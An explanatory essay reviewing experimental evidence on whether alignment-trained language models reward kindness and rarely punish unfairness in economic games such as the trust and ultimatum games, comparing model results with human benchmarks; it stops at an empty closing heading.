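# Whether alignment training makes language models generous reciprocators but reluctant punishers

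## What counts as repaying kindness and as punishing unfairness in these experiments?

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you, such as by returning a favour or getting back at someone who cheated. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied it with short games in which people divide money under fixed rules. Researchers now use the same games to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because companies have begun to let these systems negotiate and shop for people.

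Alignment training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The claim under test is that it makes language models quick to reward those who treat them well but slow to punish those who treat them badly.

The claim has three parts. Models readily reward kindness, they seldom punish unkindness, and alignment training causes both. Anyone with access to a model can check the first two by seeing how it plays. The third is harder to check because it requires comparing the same model before and after alignment training. It could also be false even if the first two are true, since the text models first learned from may already contain many examples of fair splits and forgiven insults.

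### Rewarding and punishing as separate dispositions

*Positive reciprocity* means giving something up to reward someone who has been kind or trusting, and *negative reciprocity* means giving something up to harm someone who has been unkind or unfair. A purely selfish player who will never meet the other player again does neither.

Repaying kindness raises another person's payoff and punishing unfairness lowers it. A person can be comfortable with one and not the other, so the two are not necessarily a single sense of fairness. Plenty of people tip well after good service but would never complain about a bad meal. The emotions involved also differ. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026), a review of 31 studies of how people respond to offers of money, links anger and spite to rejecting unfair offers, and agreeableness and gratitude to accepting them. Gratitude is also an obvious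 motive for repaying a favour, so it might make someone more likely to repay kindness and less likely to punish unfairness. This evidence is only suggestive, since the review covers a single game and does not track how the same people repay kindness.

In language models, too, a willingness to give doesn't always come with a willingness to punish. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran eight models through six games, 100 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its points to a stranger in 95 of 100 trials of one game. In another, where a partner had given it nothing, it punished the partner in only 13 of 100. DeepSeek-V3 did nearly the opposite, giving in 3 trials and punishing in 90.

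Someone who simply likes other people to do well will be as generous to the unkind as to the kind, and will punish nobody. In many games, this unconditional kindness looks the same as strong positive reciprocity combined with weak negative reciprocity. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know what a player gives when nobody has done anything to deserve it.

### Games about giving

The *dictator game* measures plain generosity and neither kind of reciprocity, because the partner has had no chance to be kind or unkind. In Li and Shirado's version, the model starts with 100 points and its partner with none. The model decides how many points to give and keeps the rest. A selfish player gives nothing. People are moderately generous in this game. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many experiments, found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average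 gift was 28.3% of the money.

The *trust game* adds a first move. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin describe the original design, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. A sender and a receiver each get $10. If the sender passes $5, the experimenter triples it to $15, and the receiver may send back any part of that. If the receiver returns $6, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $19. The *return share*, the fraction of the available money that goes back, is 6/15, or 40%.

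The receiver's choice measures positive reciprocity, because returning money costs the receiver and rewards someone who took a risk. The sender's choice measures trust, which is closer to a bet. The two are easy to confuse when reading studies of models. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models send money to a simple program that returned a fixed percentage. Their results bear on whether models trust but provide little evidence about whether models repay trust.

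A selfish receiver keeps everything. A selfish sender who expects this sends nothing, and both keep their original $10, although they could have shared $40 had the sender passed the full amount. Across 84 replications in 29 countries, Johnson and Mislin found that senders passed 51% of their money on average. Receivers returned an average of 36.5% of what was available to them, with averages in individual replications ranging from 17% to 56%. When the experimenter triples the money, a sender breaks even if the receiver returns one third, so at the average return rate senders gained slightly, getting back about $1.10 for each dollar sent. The published version of the analysis, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), expanded to 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which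 compares 25 models, uses nearly the same human benchmark, with about 50% sent and 37% of the tripled amount returned.

Reciprocity may explain only part of that 37%. Johnson and Mislin discuss two experiments in which people played dictator games alongside the trust game. In one, 41% of receivers passed money as dictators, when they had no favour to repay. In the other, unconditional kindness had roughly ten times the effect of reciprocity on how much receivers returned. Reciprocity still plays some part, since receivers returned a larger share in replications where senders had passed more. But a high return share from a language model is weak evidence of positive reciprocity until someone has compared it with the same model's gifts in a dictator game, or checked whether it rises with the amount sent.

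The *public goods game* is played in groups rather than pairs. In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits evenly among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends with 200. If three contribute and one holds back, the contributors get 150 each and the free rider gets 250. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so a selfish player keeps the points. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people contributed 37.7% of their endowment on average. A single contribution shows willingness to cooperate, but it is evidence of reciprocity only when the game repeats and players can respond to what the others did.

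### Games about punishing

The best-known test of negative reciprocity is the *ultimatum game*. Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the first experiment, and *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) surveys the game's history. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the proposer offers 20 points out of 100 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets 80 and the responder gets 20. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so the responder gives up 20 points and the proposer loses 80.

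A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, because something is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. Experimenters often ask responders for their *minimum acceptable offer*, the smallest share they would take. A responder who answers 30 will turn down 29 and accept 30 or more. Experimenters who ask this assume that anyone who accepts one offer would accept every better one. That is nearly always true of people, though Güth and Kocher note that a few turn down offers of more than half.

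*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. This rejection rate understates people's readiness to punish, since most offers are decent and give responders little reason to punish. Rejections rise quickly as offers fall. According to Güth and Kocher, acceptance rates approach zero for offers below 20%. The CORE Econ textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

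*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* tests whether people reject unfair offers to punish the proposer or because they are too insulted to take the money. Alongside the ordinary ultimatum game, some responders played a version in which rejecting an offer could not hurt the proposer. People rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and 6.5% in the other version. The responder gives up the same money in both, so most rejections seem to depend on the proposer losing out too. They could still come from a general dislike of unequal outcomes rather than a wish to answer unkindness. The 33.3% is well below the near-total rejection that Güth and Kocher describe for the worst offers. Experiments differ in what they count as unfair and in whom they recruit, so models have to be compared with people offer by offer rather than against a single human rejection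 rate.

In the ultimatum game, punishment is part of a bargain. Two other games separate punishment from bargaining, and both involve *costly punishment*, in which a player pays to reduce another player's payoff without gaining anything material.

In Li and Shirado's *second-party punishment* game, the punisher is the victim. Two players start with 100 points and each can give the other 50, which doubles on the way. The researchers tell the model that it gave and its partner did not, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner, leaving them with 44 and 170. In *third-party punishment*, the model is an onlooker. Participant B takes from participant C, so that B rises from 100 to 130 points and C drops to 50. The model has 100 points and can give up 6 to take 30 from B, which puts B back at 100. The model wasn't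 harmed, so revenge can't be the motive, and punishing B looks more like upholding a rule on someone else's behalf.

A selfish player never pays in either game if the encounter is a one-off. But Li and Shirado add to each prompt that "future interaction" is uncertain, and a selfish player who might meet the same partner again has a reason to look tough, and some reason to look generous in the cooperation games.

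### The prisoner's dilemma

The *prisoner's dilemma* can also measure both dispositions if it lasts more than one round. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the selfish choice because it earns more whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions, according to a meta-analytic figure that Affonso gives.

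When the same pair plays ten rounds, each player can respond to what the other did in the previous round. *P(C|C)* is the probability that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and *P(C|D)* is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. A model with a *P(C|C)* of 0.9 and a *P(C|D)* of 0.1 usually does what its partner just did, while a model with 0.9 on both usually cooperates whatever its partner did. The gap between the two probabilities matters more than either alone because it shows how much the partner's behaviour affects the player's.

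A low P(C|D) is not quite punishment in the sense of the earlier games, because a player who stops cooperating with a defector gains a point instead of losing one. Selfish players do it too. When the last round is known, a selfish player defects in every round. Defecting in round ten has no later consequences, so the player has no reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. People only partly follow this reasoning. Affonso reports that their cooperation typically falls over the rounds but is still 10 to 20% in the last one.

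### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build these models in stages. They first train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which produces a *base model*. If a base model is asked how many of its 100 points it will give away, it may answer or it may add a second question, because the text could plausibly continue either way.

The next step is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers, many written by people, and train the model to produce similar answers. Then, in preference training, the model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters or another AI system pick the best one. In the classic recipe, developers train a second model on these choices to score new answers, then adjust the first model until it produces higher-scoring ones. Instruction tuning and preference training together make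 up alignment training, which produces an *aligned model*.

Presumably, very little alignment training involves economic games. If it changes how a model plays them, this is probably a side effect of rewarding helpful and considerate answers in general. Li and Shirado suggest something similar. They write that the text models learn from contains every kind of response to a social dilemma, and that training with human feedback makes the cooperative ones more prominent. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. All eight of their models were finished assistants, not base models.

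*Reasoning models* get a further round of training on problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model works through each problem at length before it answers, and the training reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Since a reasoning model has usually had alignment training as well, either kind of training could be the cause if it plays selfishly.

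### Points instead of money

In human experiments, a player who rejects an offer of $20 gives up real money. Models usually play for points that exist only in the prompt, so words such as "cost" and "sacrifice" apply to them only loosely. Unpaid people play the ultimatum game in much the same way as paid people, which suggests that the lack of real stakes may matter little in that game. But payment does seem to matter when one answer looks nicer than the other, as when people share money with strangers, and alignment training rewards answers that look nice.

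Models may also have learned about these games in training, so experimenters take some precautions. Affonso labels the choices in the prisoner's dilemma with arbitrary letters, so that the word "cooperate" never appears among the options. Li and Shirado did not tell the models how many rounds to expect in a repeated public goods game, partly because the models may have learned from the literature how one ought to play. Neither precaution hides the payoffs, and a model trained on many textbooks that use the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 may well recognise them.

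## Do language models repay trust more generously than people?

Some early chatbots repaid trust more generously than people, at least on the measure researchers used to compare them. For newer models the question is mostly open, because researchers usually make the model the sender and record how much it trusts.

### Three chatbots and 82 women

Between November 2023 and January 2024, researchers had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini) play one-round and six-round versions of the trust game. With default instructions, the chatbots returned between 23% and 32% of the money available to them, while a comparison group of 82 women returned 17%. ChatGPT-4 trusted and repaid the most. Claude and Bard scored higher than people in some versions of the game and lower in others. When the researchers told the chatbots to play as selfish people, all three trusted and repaid less than the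 real people did.

The 17% is well below the 37% in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, partly because the researchers counted the receiver's own starting money as part of what the receiver could return. The usual return share counts only the tripled transfer. If both players start with $10 and the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15 and holds $25. Returning $5.55 is then 37% of the $15 but only 22% of the $25. By the same arithmetic, the women's 17% would be about 28% on the usual scale, and the chatbots' 23 to 32% would be about 38 to 53%. These figures are rough, because the true conversion depends on how much each sender passed. But they suggest that the women were somewhat less generous than people in other experiments, which made the chatbots look better by comparison.

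Counting the starting money also makes the return share rise with the amount sent, even when the receiver follows the same rule. Suppose a receiver always returns a third of the tripled transfer. If the sender passes $2, the receiver returns $2 out of $16, or 12.5%. If the sender passes $8, the receiver returns $8 out of $34, or 23.5%. ChatGPT-4 was also a more trusting sender than people were. If its receivers faced equally trusting senders, some of its apparent generosity could be an artefact of the measure.

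The effective sample is also smaller than the number of games suggests, because the researchers often had a chatbot generate many games within one query. A model generates its twentieth game with the previous nineteen in its context and may simply continue the pattern, so the games are not independent. Twenty games from one query might provide little more information than one or two would, and a statistical test that treats them as twenty separate observations will overstate the certainty of the result.

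What I would call the most serious problem for a claim about reciprocity is a different finding from the same experiment.

The chatbots' responses to their partners' actions and to changes in the rules looked random. A chatbot that returns a lot on average is generous, but it isn't reciprocating if the amount doesn't depend on what its partner did.

### Telling repayment from generosity

Averages alone cannot show the difference. Imagine two receivers who each play three trust games under the usual rules. The numbers are made up.

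| Sender passes | Receiver gets | Fixed giver returns | Responsive receiver returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $6 | $5 | $2 |
| $5 | $15 | $5 | $5 |
| $8 | $24 | $5 | $8 |
| **Total: $15** | **$45** | **$15** | **$15** |

Both receivers return an average of $5 a game, which is a third of all the money they get. But the fixed giver returns the same amount however much the sender risked, while the responsive receiver returns more to senders who risked more. They therefore differ in the slope of returns on amounts sent, meaning how much the return rises for each extra dollar sent, which is 0 for the fixed giver and 1 for the responsive receiver.

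A receiver can have a positive slope without reciprocating. Suppose a third receiver only wants both players to finish with the same amount. When the sender passes $2, the sender has $8 left and the receiver has $16, so the receiver returns $4 and both end with $12. The receiver returns $10 when the sender passes $5, and $16 when the sender passes $8. This receiver's slope is 2, steeper than the responsive receiver's, even though this receiver doesn't care whether the sender was kind. This matters for language models because an equal split is an obvious way for an assistant to seem fair.

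If the sender passes $5 in the trust game, the players hold $5 and $25 before the receiver decides how much to return. To rule out a preference for equality, an experimenter can hand out those same balances directly and ask the richer player how much to give. Someone who wants equality gives $10 in both cases, while someone who is repaying trust gives less in the control. An ordinary dictator game is a rougher control because the partner starts with nothing instead of the sender's $5.

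### Earlier evidence that models respond to kindness

The clearest evidence that models react to how a partner treated them comes from a variant of the dictator game. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023, later revised to cover models from 2024), Leng and Yuan had a simulated partner choose between a payoff that helped the model and one that harmed it. The model then made a similar choice that affected the partner. Helping the partner never increased the model's own payoff and usually reduced it. Leng and Yuan measured direct reciprocity as the probability that the model helped after the partner had helped it, minus the probability that it helped after the partner had harmed it.

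Each of eight models completed 1,200 runs across this test and a version with a third party. Seven of the eight helped more often after receiving help. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It was up to 20 percentage points for models from Meta's LLaMA family and for Mixtral, Mistral's larger model, and was not statistically significant for the small Mistral 7B. Since the same models faced both kind and unkind partners, unconditional generosity cannot explain these results.

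The gap combines reward and punishment, though. Suppose a model helps 80% of the time after kindness and 60% of the time after harm. The gap is all reward if the model helps 60% of the time when the partner has done nothing, and all punishment if it helps 80% of the time. Leng and Yuan's measure is 20 points either way, so it shows that these models reciprocate, but not whether they are better at repaying kindness than at punishing unkindness.

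In the third-party version, the model observed the partner help or harm someone else before deciding how to treat that partner. Several models, including GPT-3.5, responded about as strongly as when the partner had helped or harmed them directly. People typically care more about how others treat them personally. These models may therefore be rewarding good behaviour in general rather than returning a favour. Rewarding good behaviour would still produce generous returns in a trust game.

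Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, studied the sender's side of the trust game. They gave each model 53 invented identities, with names, jobs and backgrounds, and had it play with $10. They also ran a dictator-game control, in which the experimenter still tripled the money but the receiver could not return any. The drop in the amount sent shows how much of the sending depends on the hope of getting something back.

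GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 when the recipient couldn't return any money. People sent $6.00 and $3.60, respectively. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity in a human-like way, and like people, it did send more when a return was possible. But the prospect of a return accounts for only about 9% of what GPT-4 sent, compared with 40% of what people sent. Most of GPT-4's apparent trust looks like giving. That makes sense if its choices favor good outcomes for everyone, since the recipient gets three dollars for each dollar sent.

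Xie and colleagues also ran repeated trust games between pairs of language models. The fraction of the transfer that the receiver returned stayed roughly stable from round to round in 14 of 16 GPT-4 pairs and 9 of 16 GPT-3.5 pairs. This is compatible with reciprocity, since a receiver who returns a stable fraction gives back more when sent more. But it is a weak test, because the amounts sent also changed little between rounds in all 16 GPT-4 pairs. If a sender passes about $5 every time, a receiver who always returns $5 will have a stable fraction too.

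### Do newer models trust less?

Most later studies measure how much a model sends in the trust game, but not how much it returns. In the trust-game prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the model chooses only the amount to send. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, similarly measured how much GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 were willing to invest with a partner. They note that people sometimes send money even when the receiver cannot return any, so a large investment isn't necessarily a sign of trust.

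These studies show that newer models differ a great deal as senders. Affonso's trust index, for example, ranges from 0.03 to 0.66 across 25 models. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek and GPT models and found what they call a collapse of trust in two of OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model played ten rounds as the sender, with $10 to spend each round, against a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money. Li and colleagues told the models to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk.

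Trust collapsed when the models were told to maximise profit. Against a program that returned everything, a sender could turn each $10 into $30 and finish with $300. O1-mini finished with 33% of that, which is what a sender gets by never sending anything. O3-mini got 40%, equivalent to sending about $1 a round. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, got 75%, equivalent to a little over $6 a round. It planned in its written reasoning to "test the waters" with a small amount and send more if the partner returned some. O1-mini's reasoning treated the game as a single round and assumed the receiver would keep everything.

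Sending everything would have earned the most, so this was a failure to make money as much as a failure to trust. The result also depended heavily on the instructions. When told to be helpful, o3-mini earned 96% of the maximum against the same program, or more than $9 a round. So the results don't show that newer GPT models have lost a general willingness to trust. A receiver who reasoned as o1-mini did would return nothing in a one-off game, but o1-mini didn't play the receiver in this experiment.

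### What models expect receivers to return

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, came closer to studying the receiver's side. They tried to measure what share each of 20 models expects a receiver to return before the model has much evidence. They start with a fraction, say 0.8, and generate five imaginary games in which receivers return about 80% of what they get. The model sees these games and predicts what fraction a new receiver will return. If it predicts 0.65, the researchers show it five new games generated using 0.65, and they repeat this process for 30 rounds.

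Five games are only weak evidence, so each prediction moves slightly towards what the model already assumed. Yan and colleagues started 30 runs from each of nine fractions between 0.1 and 0.9. For a given model, the runs converged on the same distribution wherever they started, which the researchers take to be the model's prior.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made predictions of how much receivers would return that came closest to the human distribution, which has a mean of 37.2%. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Predictions from some models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had two peaks, as if they alternated between two assumptions about how receivers behave.

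These numbers are weak evidence of the models' own trustworthiness, although Yan and colleagues interpret them as a measure of it. The prompt tells the model to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher and to predict what "player B" will do. A model that has learned the trust-game literature could answer 37% even if it would be far more or far less generous itself. GPT-5.2's lower figure might mean only that it predicts less generosity from people.

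They checked the link by having models play the receiver after seeing one earlier game. For GPT-4.1, predictions based on its own prior had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned. Predictions based on the human distribution did slightly worse but also rounded to 0.82, and predictions that assumed every return share was equally likely reached 0.79. Most of the predictive success therefore seems to come from the earlier game. The comparison also cannot reveal much about GPT-4.1 in particular, because its prior is so similar to the human one.

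This check varied the amount sent from $0 to $8, which provided the kind of data needed to estimate a slope. But Yan and colleagues used the data to test a model in which the expected return is the same fraction regardless of the amount sent. They acknowledge that the fraction might change with the amount. A test of reciprocity needs to measure any such change.

GPT-4.1's predictions depended on how the researchers described the sender. It predicted that the receiver would return about 18% to a sender described as neither kind nor competent, 20% to one who was competent but not kind, 35% to one who was kind but not competent, and 45% to one who was both. GPT-4.1 evidently associates kindness with getting more back, although the sender was only described as kind and had done nothing in the game to show it.

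A model's expectations can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described people who use AI assistants as helpful to others, and another on documents that described them as exploitative. Both copies then saw a record in which an AI-assistant user had returned generous amounts in ten earlier games. They predicted almost the same return if they sent the full $10, $15.20 and $14.90, yet the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent $3.70. A model's forecast of what receivers will return may therefore reveal little about what it would return itself.

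Kumar and colleagues also included a control that would be useful for studying receivers. In some games a random device, rather than the other player, decided how much came back. After seeing a record of ten low returns, the copy trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents when a person had chosen those returns and $7.19 when the device had. The amounts in the record were identical, so the copy must have been responding to whether a person or the device had chosen them. A similar test for receivers would have the device choose how much the sender passes. If a receiver returned as much after a large transfer chosen by the device as after one chosen by the sender, it would not be reciprocating.

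### How much newer models give without being asked to repay anything

Results from dictator games suggest that when a newer model returns money generously, much of that generosity might be unconditional. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave away more than people did. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found more mixed results across ten models. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and for the other four it depended on how much money was at stake. Only five of the ten offered more when the other player could reject the offer, so the amounts the other five gave may have depended little on how the other player would respond.

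If the models that gave little returned a high share, that would be much better evidence of reciprocity than if the generous ones did. But neither study has the same models play as receivers in a trust game, so there are no returns to compare with the baseline.

Two benchmarks from 2026 include the second player's decision. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds the original 1995 trust experiment with models in place of students. It tests whether the models reproduce the direction of the human effects, which they could do while returning much more or much less than people. *M3-BENCH* (2026) has a task in which an employer sets a wage and a worker decides how much costly effort to put in. Paying a good wage up front resembles passing money to a receiver, and the benchmark records a "reciprocity slope", the rise in effort as the wage goes up. The slope would distinguish a worker who tries harder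 for a generous employer from one who always tries hard, but it would not by itself show whether the motive is gratitude or a preference for equality, since a higher wage also leaves the worker better off relative to the employer.

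## Do language models reject unfair offers?

Most language models that researchers have tested accept offers that many people would reject, though a few small models accept only offers close to half. Accepting low offers is weak evidence on its own that a model is kind but unwilling to punish, because a selfish player would accept them too. To distinguish the two, we also need to know how much the same model gives away when it decides the split.

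### Six models in both roles

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both sides of the ultimatum game, making offers as proposers and naming a minimum acceptable offer as responders. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The model either played for itself or advised a person. These variations gave 16 conditions in each role. They ran each condition at least 50 times, resetting the model between runs so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

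| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% on average and often reject offers below 20%. Four of the six models would, on average, accept offers that low. GPT-5 mini would take 20 cents out of $100. The two smallest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, are more demanding than most people and also offer more than half.

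### How much a responder dislikes being behind

A minimum acceptable offer can be converted into a measure of how much the responder dislikes getting less than the other player. The usual formula comes from a 1999 theory of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a responder gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the outcome is worth this much to the responder:

x − a(y − x)

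The weight a is the cost, in dollars, of being one dollar behind. A selfish responder has an a of 0.

Suppose the total is 1 and the proposer offers a share s that is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder ends up behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder should therefore accept only if s is at least a(1 − 2s), which rearranges to:

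s ≥ a / (1 + 2a)

A responder whose minimum acceptable share is s has a weight of s / (1 − 2s). A minimum of 25% therefore implies a weight of 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B's minimum of 10% implies a weight of 0.125, and GPT-5 mini's 0.2% implies about 0.002. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical range for people, which corresponds to minimums of 27% to 33%.

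The formula becomes unreliable near an equal split. The minimum never reaches 50%, however large a gets, so a small change in a high minimum produces a large change in a. Mistral's minimum of 46.7% implies a weight of about 7, but this is because it usually rejects anything below half, not because it is seven times as averse to inequality as people are.

Small sums can also distort estimates of a, the responder's aversion to getting less than the proposer. Corazzini and colleagues had Google's Gemma-7B divide pools of 2 to 10 units in whole numbers. It accepted any positive offer, yet they estimated its a at 0.454, not far below the human range. The smallest positive offer in a pool of 3 is a third of the total, so a responder with an a as high as 1 could accept it. Accepting 1 unit from a pool of 10 requires an a of at most 0.125. Because accepting every positive offer only sets an upper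 limit on a, the estimate of 0.454 is probably too high.

Even when the parameter *a* is measured well, it does not quite capture negative reciprocity, because the formula depends only on who gets what. It gives the same result whether a greedy proposer or a roll of the dice produced the split.

### Two readings of acceptance

Suppose a proposer offers 5 points out of 100 and the responder accepts. The responder may not mind unfair treatment, and may be generous when it has points to give. Or it may simply want as many points as possible, and 5 is more than 0. In both cases a is close to 0, so the responder's choice doesn't show which explanation is right. Only the first explanation fits the claim about alignment training, while the second describes the selfish player of economics textbooks.

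The two kinds of responder differ when generosity costs them something. GPT-5 mini almost never punishes, but it isn't generous either. It offered only 7.5% on average, which suggests that it was mostly maximising its payoff. One of its explanations that Araujo and Uhlig quote is that a rational responder should accept anything above zero, so offering 1% would earn the most.

An experiment on a smaller model suggests that generosity and willingness to reject low offers can increase together. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B when they told it to be generous and when they told it to be selfish in the dictator game. They then used the difference to shift the model's activity toward generosity or selfishness, with no instruction about character in the prompt. Shifting it toward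 generosity raised both the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the minimum it would accept, while shifting it toward selfishness lowered both.

If this model's low minimums came from kindness, making it more generous should have lowered them further, so the result fits the selfish reading better. But the intervention may have pushed the model towards equality rather than kindness. Many of the internal components that were involved promoted words such as "split" and "equal", or "zero" and "minimal". A model drawn towards 50 whenever it divides 100 would both offer and demand more. Zhang and colleagues found that the same intervention barely changed the answers to three short reasoning puzzles, so it doesn't shift every number the model produces, but it could still shift every division of money.

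### Which models give a lot and accept little?

GPT-4o best fits the profile of a generous reciprocator that is reluctant to punish. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, it gave away $50 of $100 as a dictator and, as a responder, was willing to accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs. A dictator's partner cannot reject the split, so fear of rejection cannot explain the $50. Neither game shows whether GPT-4o repays kindness.

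The same experiment included three other models. Qwen2.5-7B also gave more than people and accepted less. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than people but did not accept less. Llama-3.1-8B accepted less than people without giving more. So two of the four models did both. Gemma-7B probably does too, since it accepted any positive offer and proposed 46 to 48% when the researchers gave the players gendered names. But it might have offered less to a partner who couldn't refuse.

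In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) presented GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 offers that people had made in an earlier experiment with 100 coins, instead of asking the models for the minimum they would accept. With no persona in the prompt, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins, whereas people's acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer. When the models made offers themselves, GPT-4o's centred on 40 coins, Claude's most common offer was 50, and Gemini almost always offered 40.

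This is a weaker version of the same profile. The acceptance rate levels off above 20 coins, which suggests that the models refused at least some offers below that. A minimum acceptable offer of 20% would imply an a of about 0.33, well below the human range but far from zero. The 1,000 responders also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent responders would. Kitadai and colleagues set the models to always give their most likely answer, so without personas, repeating an offer of 15 coins is close to asking the same question again.

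Both experiments used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which seems to have been less willing to accept actual offers than its stated minimum would suggest. Li and Shirado's models gave different minimums again, near 10%. Asking for the lowest acceptable share may elicit the textbook answer that something is better than nothing, while a specific insulting offer may lead the model to respond more as people do. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it is a reason to distrust comparisons between a minimum from one study and a rejection rate from another.

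Of the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested, only Llama 3.3 70B clearly fits the pattern of generous offers and reluctance to punish. On average, it offers 44% and sets the minimum it would accept at 10%. Gemma 3 and the distilled DeepSeek model also accept low offers, but they offer less than people typically do. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B make generous offers but reject low ones. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026.

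### Stakes and opponents

Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour varied so much by situation that its averages describe very little of it. When it played for itself with $10 at stake, it offered about 92%, but when it advised a person, it recommended about 20%. Araujo and Uhlig's regression implies that when the model played for itself against another AI, the minimum offer it would accept rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. In the other three combinations of players, the minimum started at about 7% and fell as the stakes grew. The model therefore fits the profile of generosity and reluctance to punish when it plays for itself against a person. It doesn't fit when it advises someone, because its offers are low, or when it plays for itself against another AI over a large sum, because it demands about half.

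Llama 3.2 3B's average minimum of 36% is similarly misleading. The model advised people to accept nothing less than 50%, whatever the stakes, but when it played for itself against another AI, its minimum was about 23% for a $10 sum and fell towards zero as the sum increased.

Overall, higher stakes reduced the minimum share that three models would accept. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the minimum by 6.6 percentage points for DeepSeek, 5.8 for Gemma and 4.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The minimum hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Mistral, and it rose by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

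People also reject low offers less often when more money is at stake. Polachek and colleagues describe an experiment by Steffen Andersen and others in northeast India, in which the sums ranged from about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. DeepSeek's minimum acceptable offer falls from about 24% of $10 to about 4% of $10,000, but the most it would give up by rejecting an offer rises from $2.40 to roughly $380.

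If alignment training had made models reluctant to punish people in particular, they should accept lower offers from people than from AIs. Only some models do. Llama 3.3 70B's minimum acceptable offer was about 15 points lower when the proposer was a person, and Gemma's was about 3 points lower, but DeepSeek's was 6 points higher and Llama 3.2 3B's was 13 points higher. The differences for GPT-5 mini and Mistral were under 2 points.

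The comparison between playing for oneself and advising someone is harder to interpret because the wording also changed. A model playing for itself had to give the lowest share it "would accept", while a model advising a person had to give the lowest share the person "should accept". The second question calls for a recommendation, and a model might recommend taking any positive amount even if it would require a fairer share for itself. Llama 3.2 3B gave a higher minimum as an adviser, but the wording may partly explain why DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B gave lower ones.

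### Are high offers generous or cautious?

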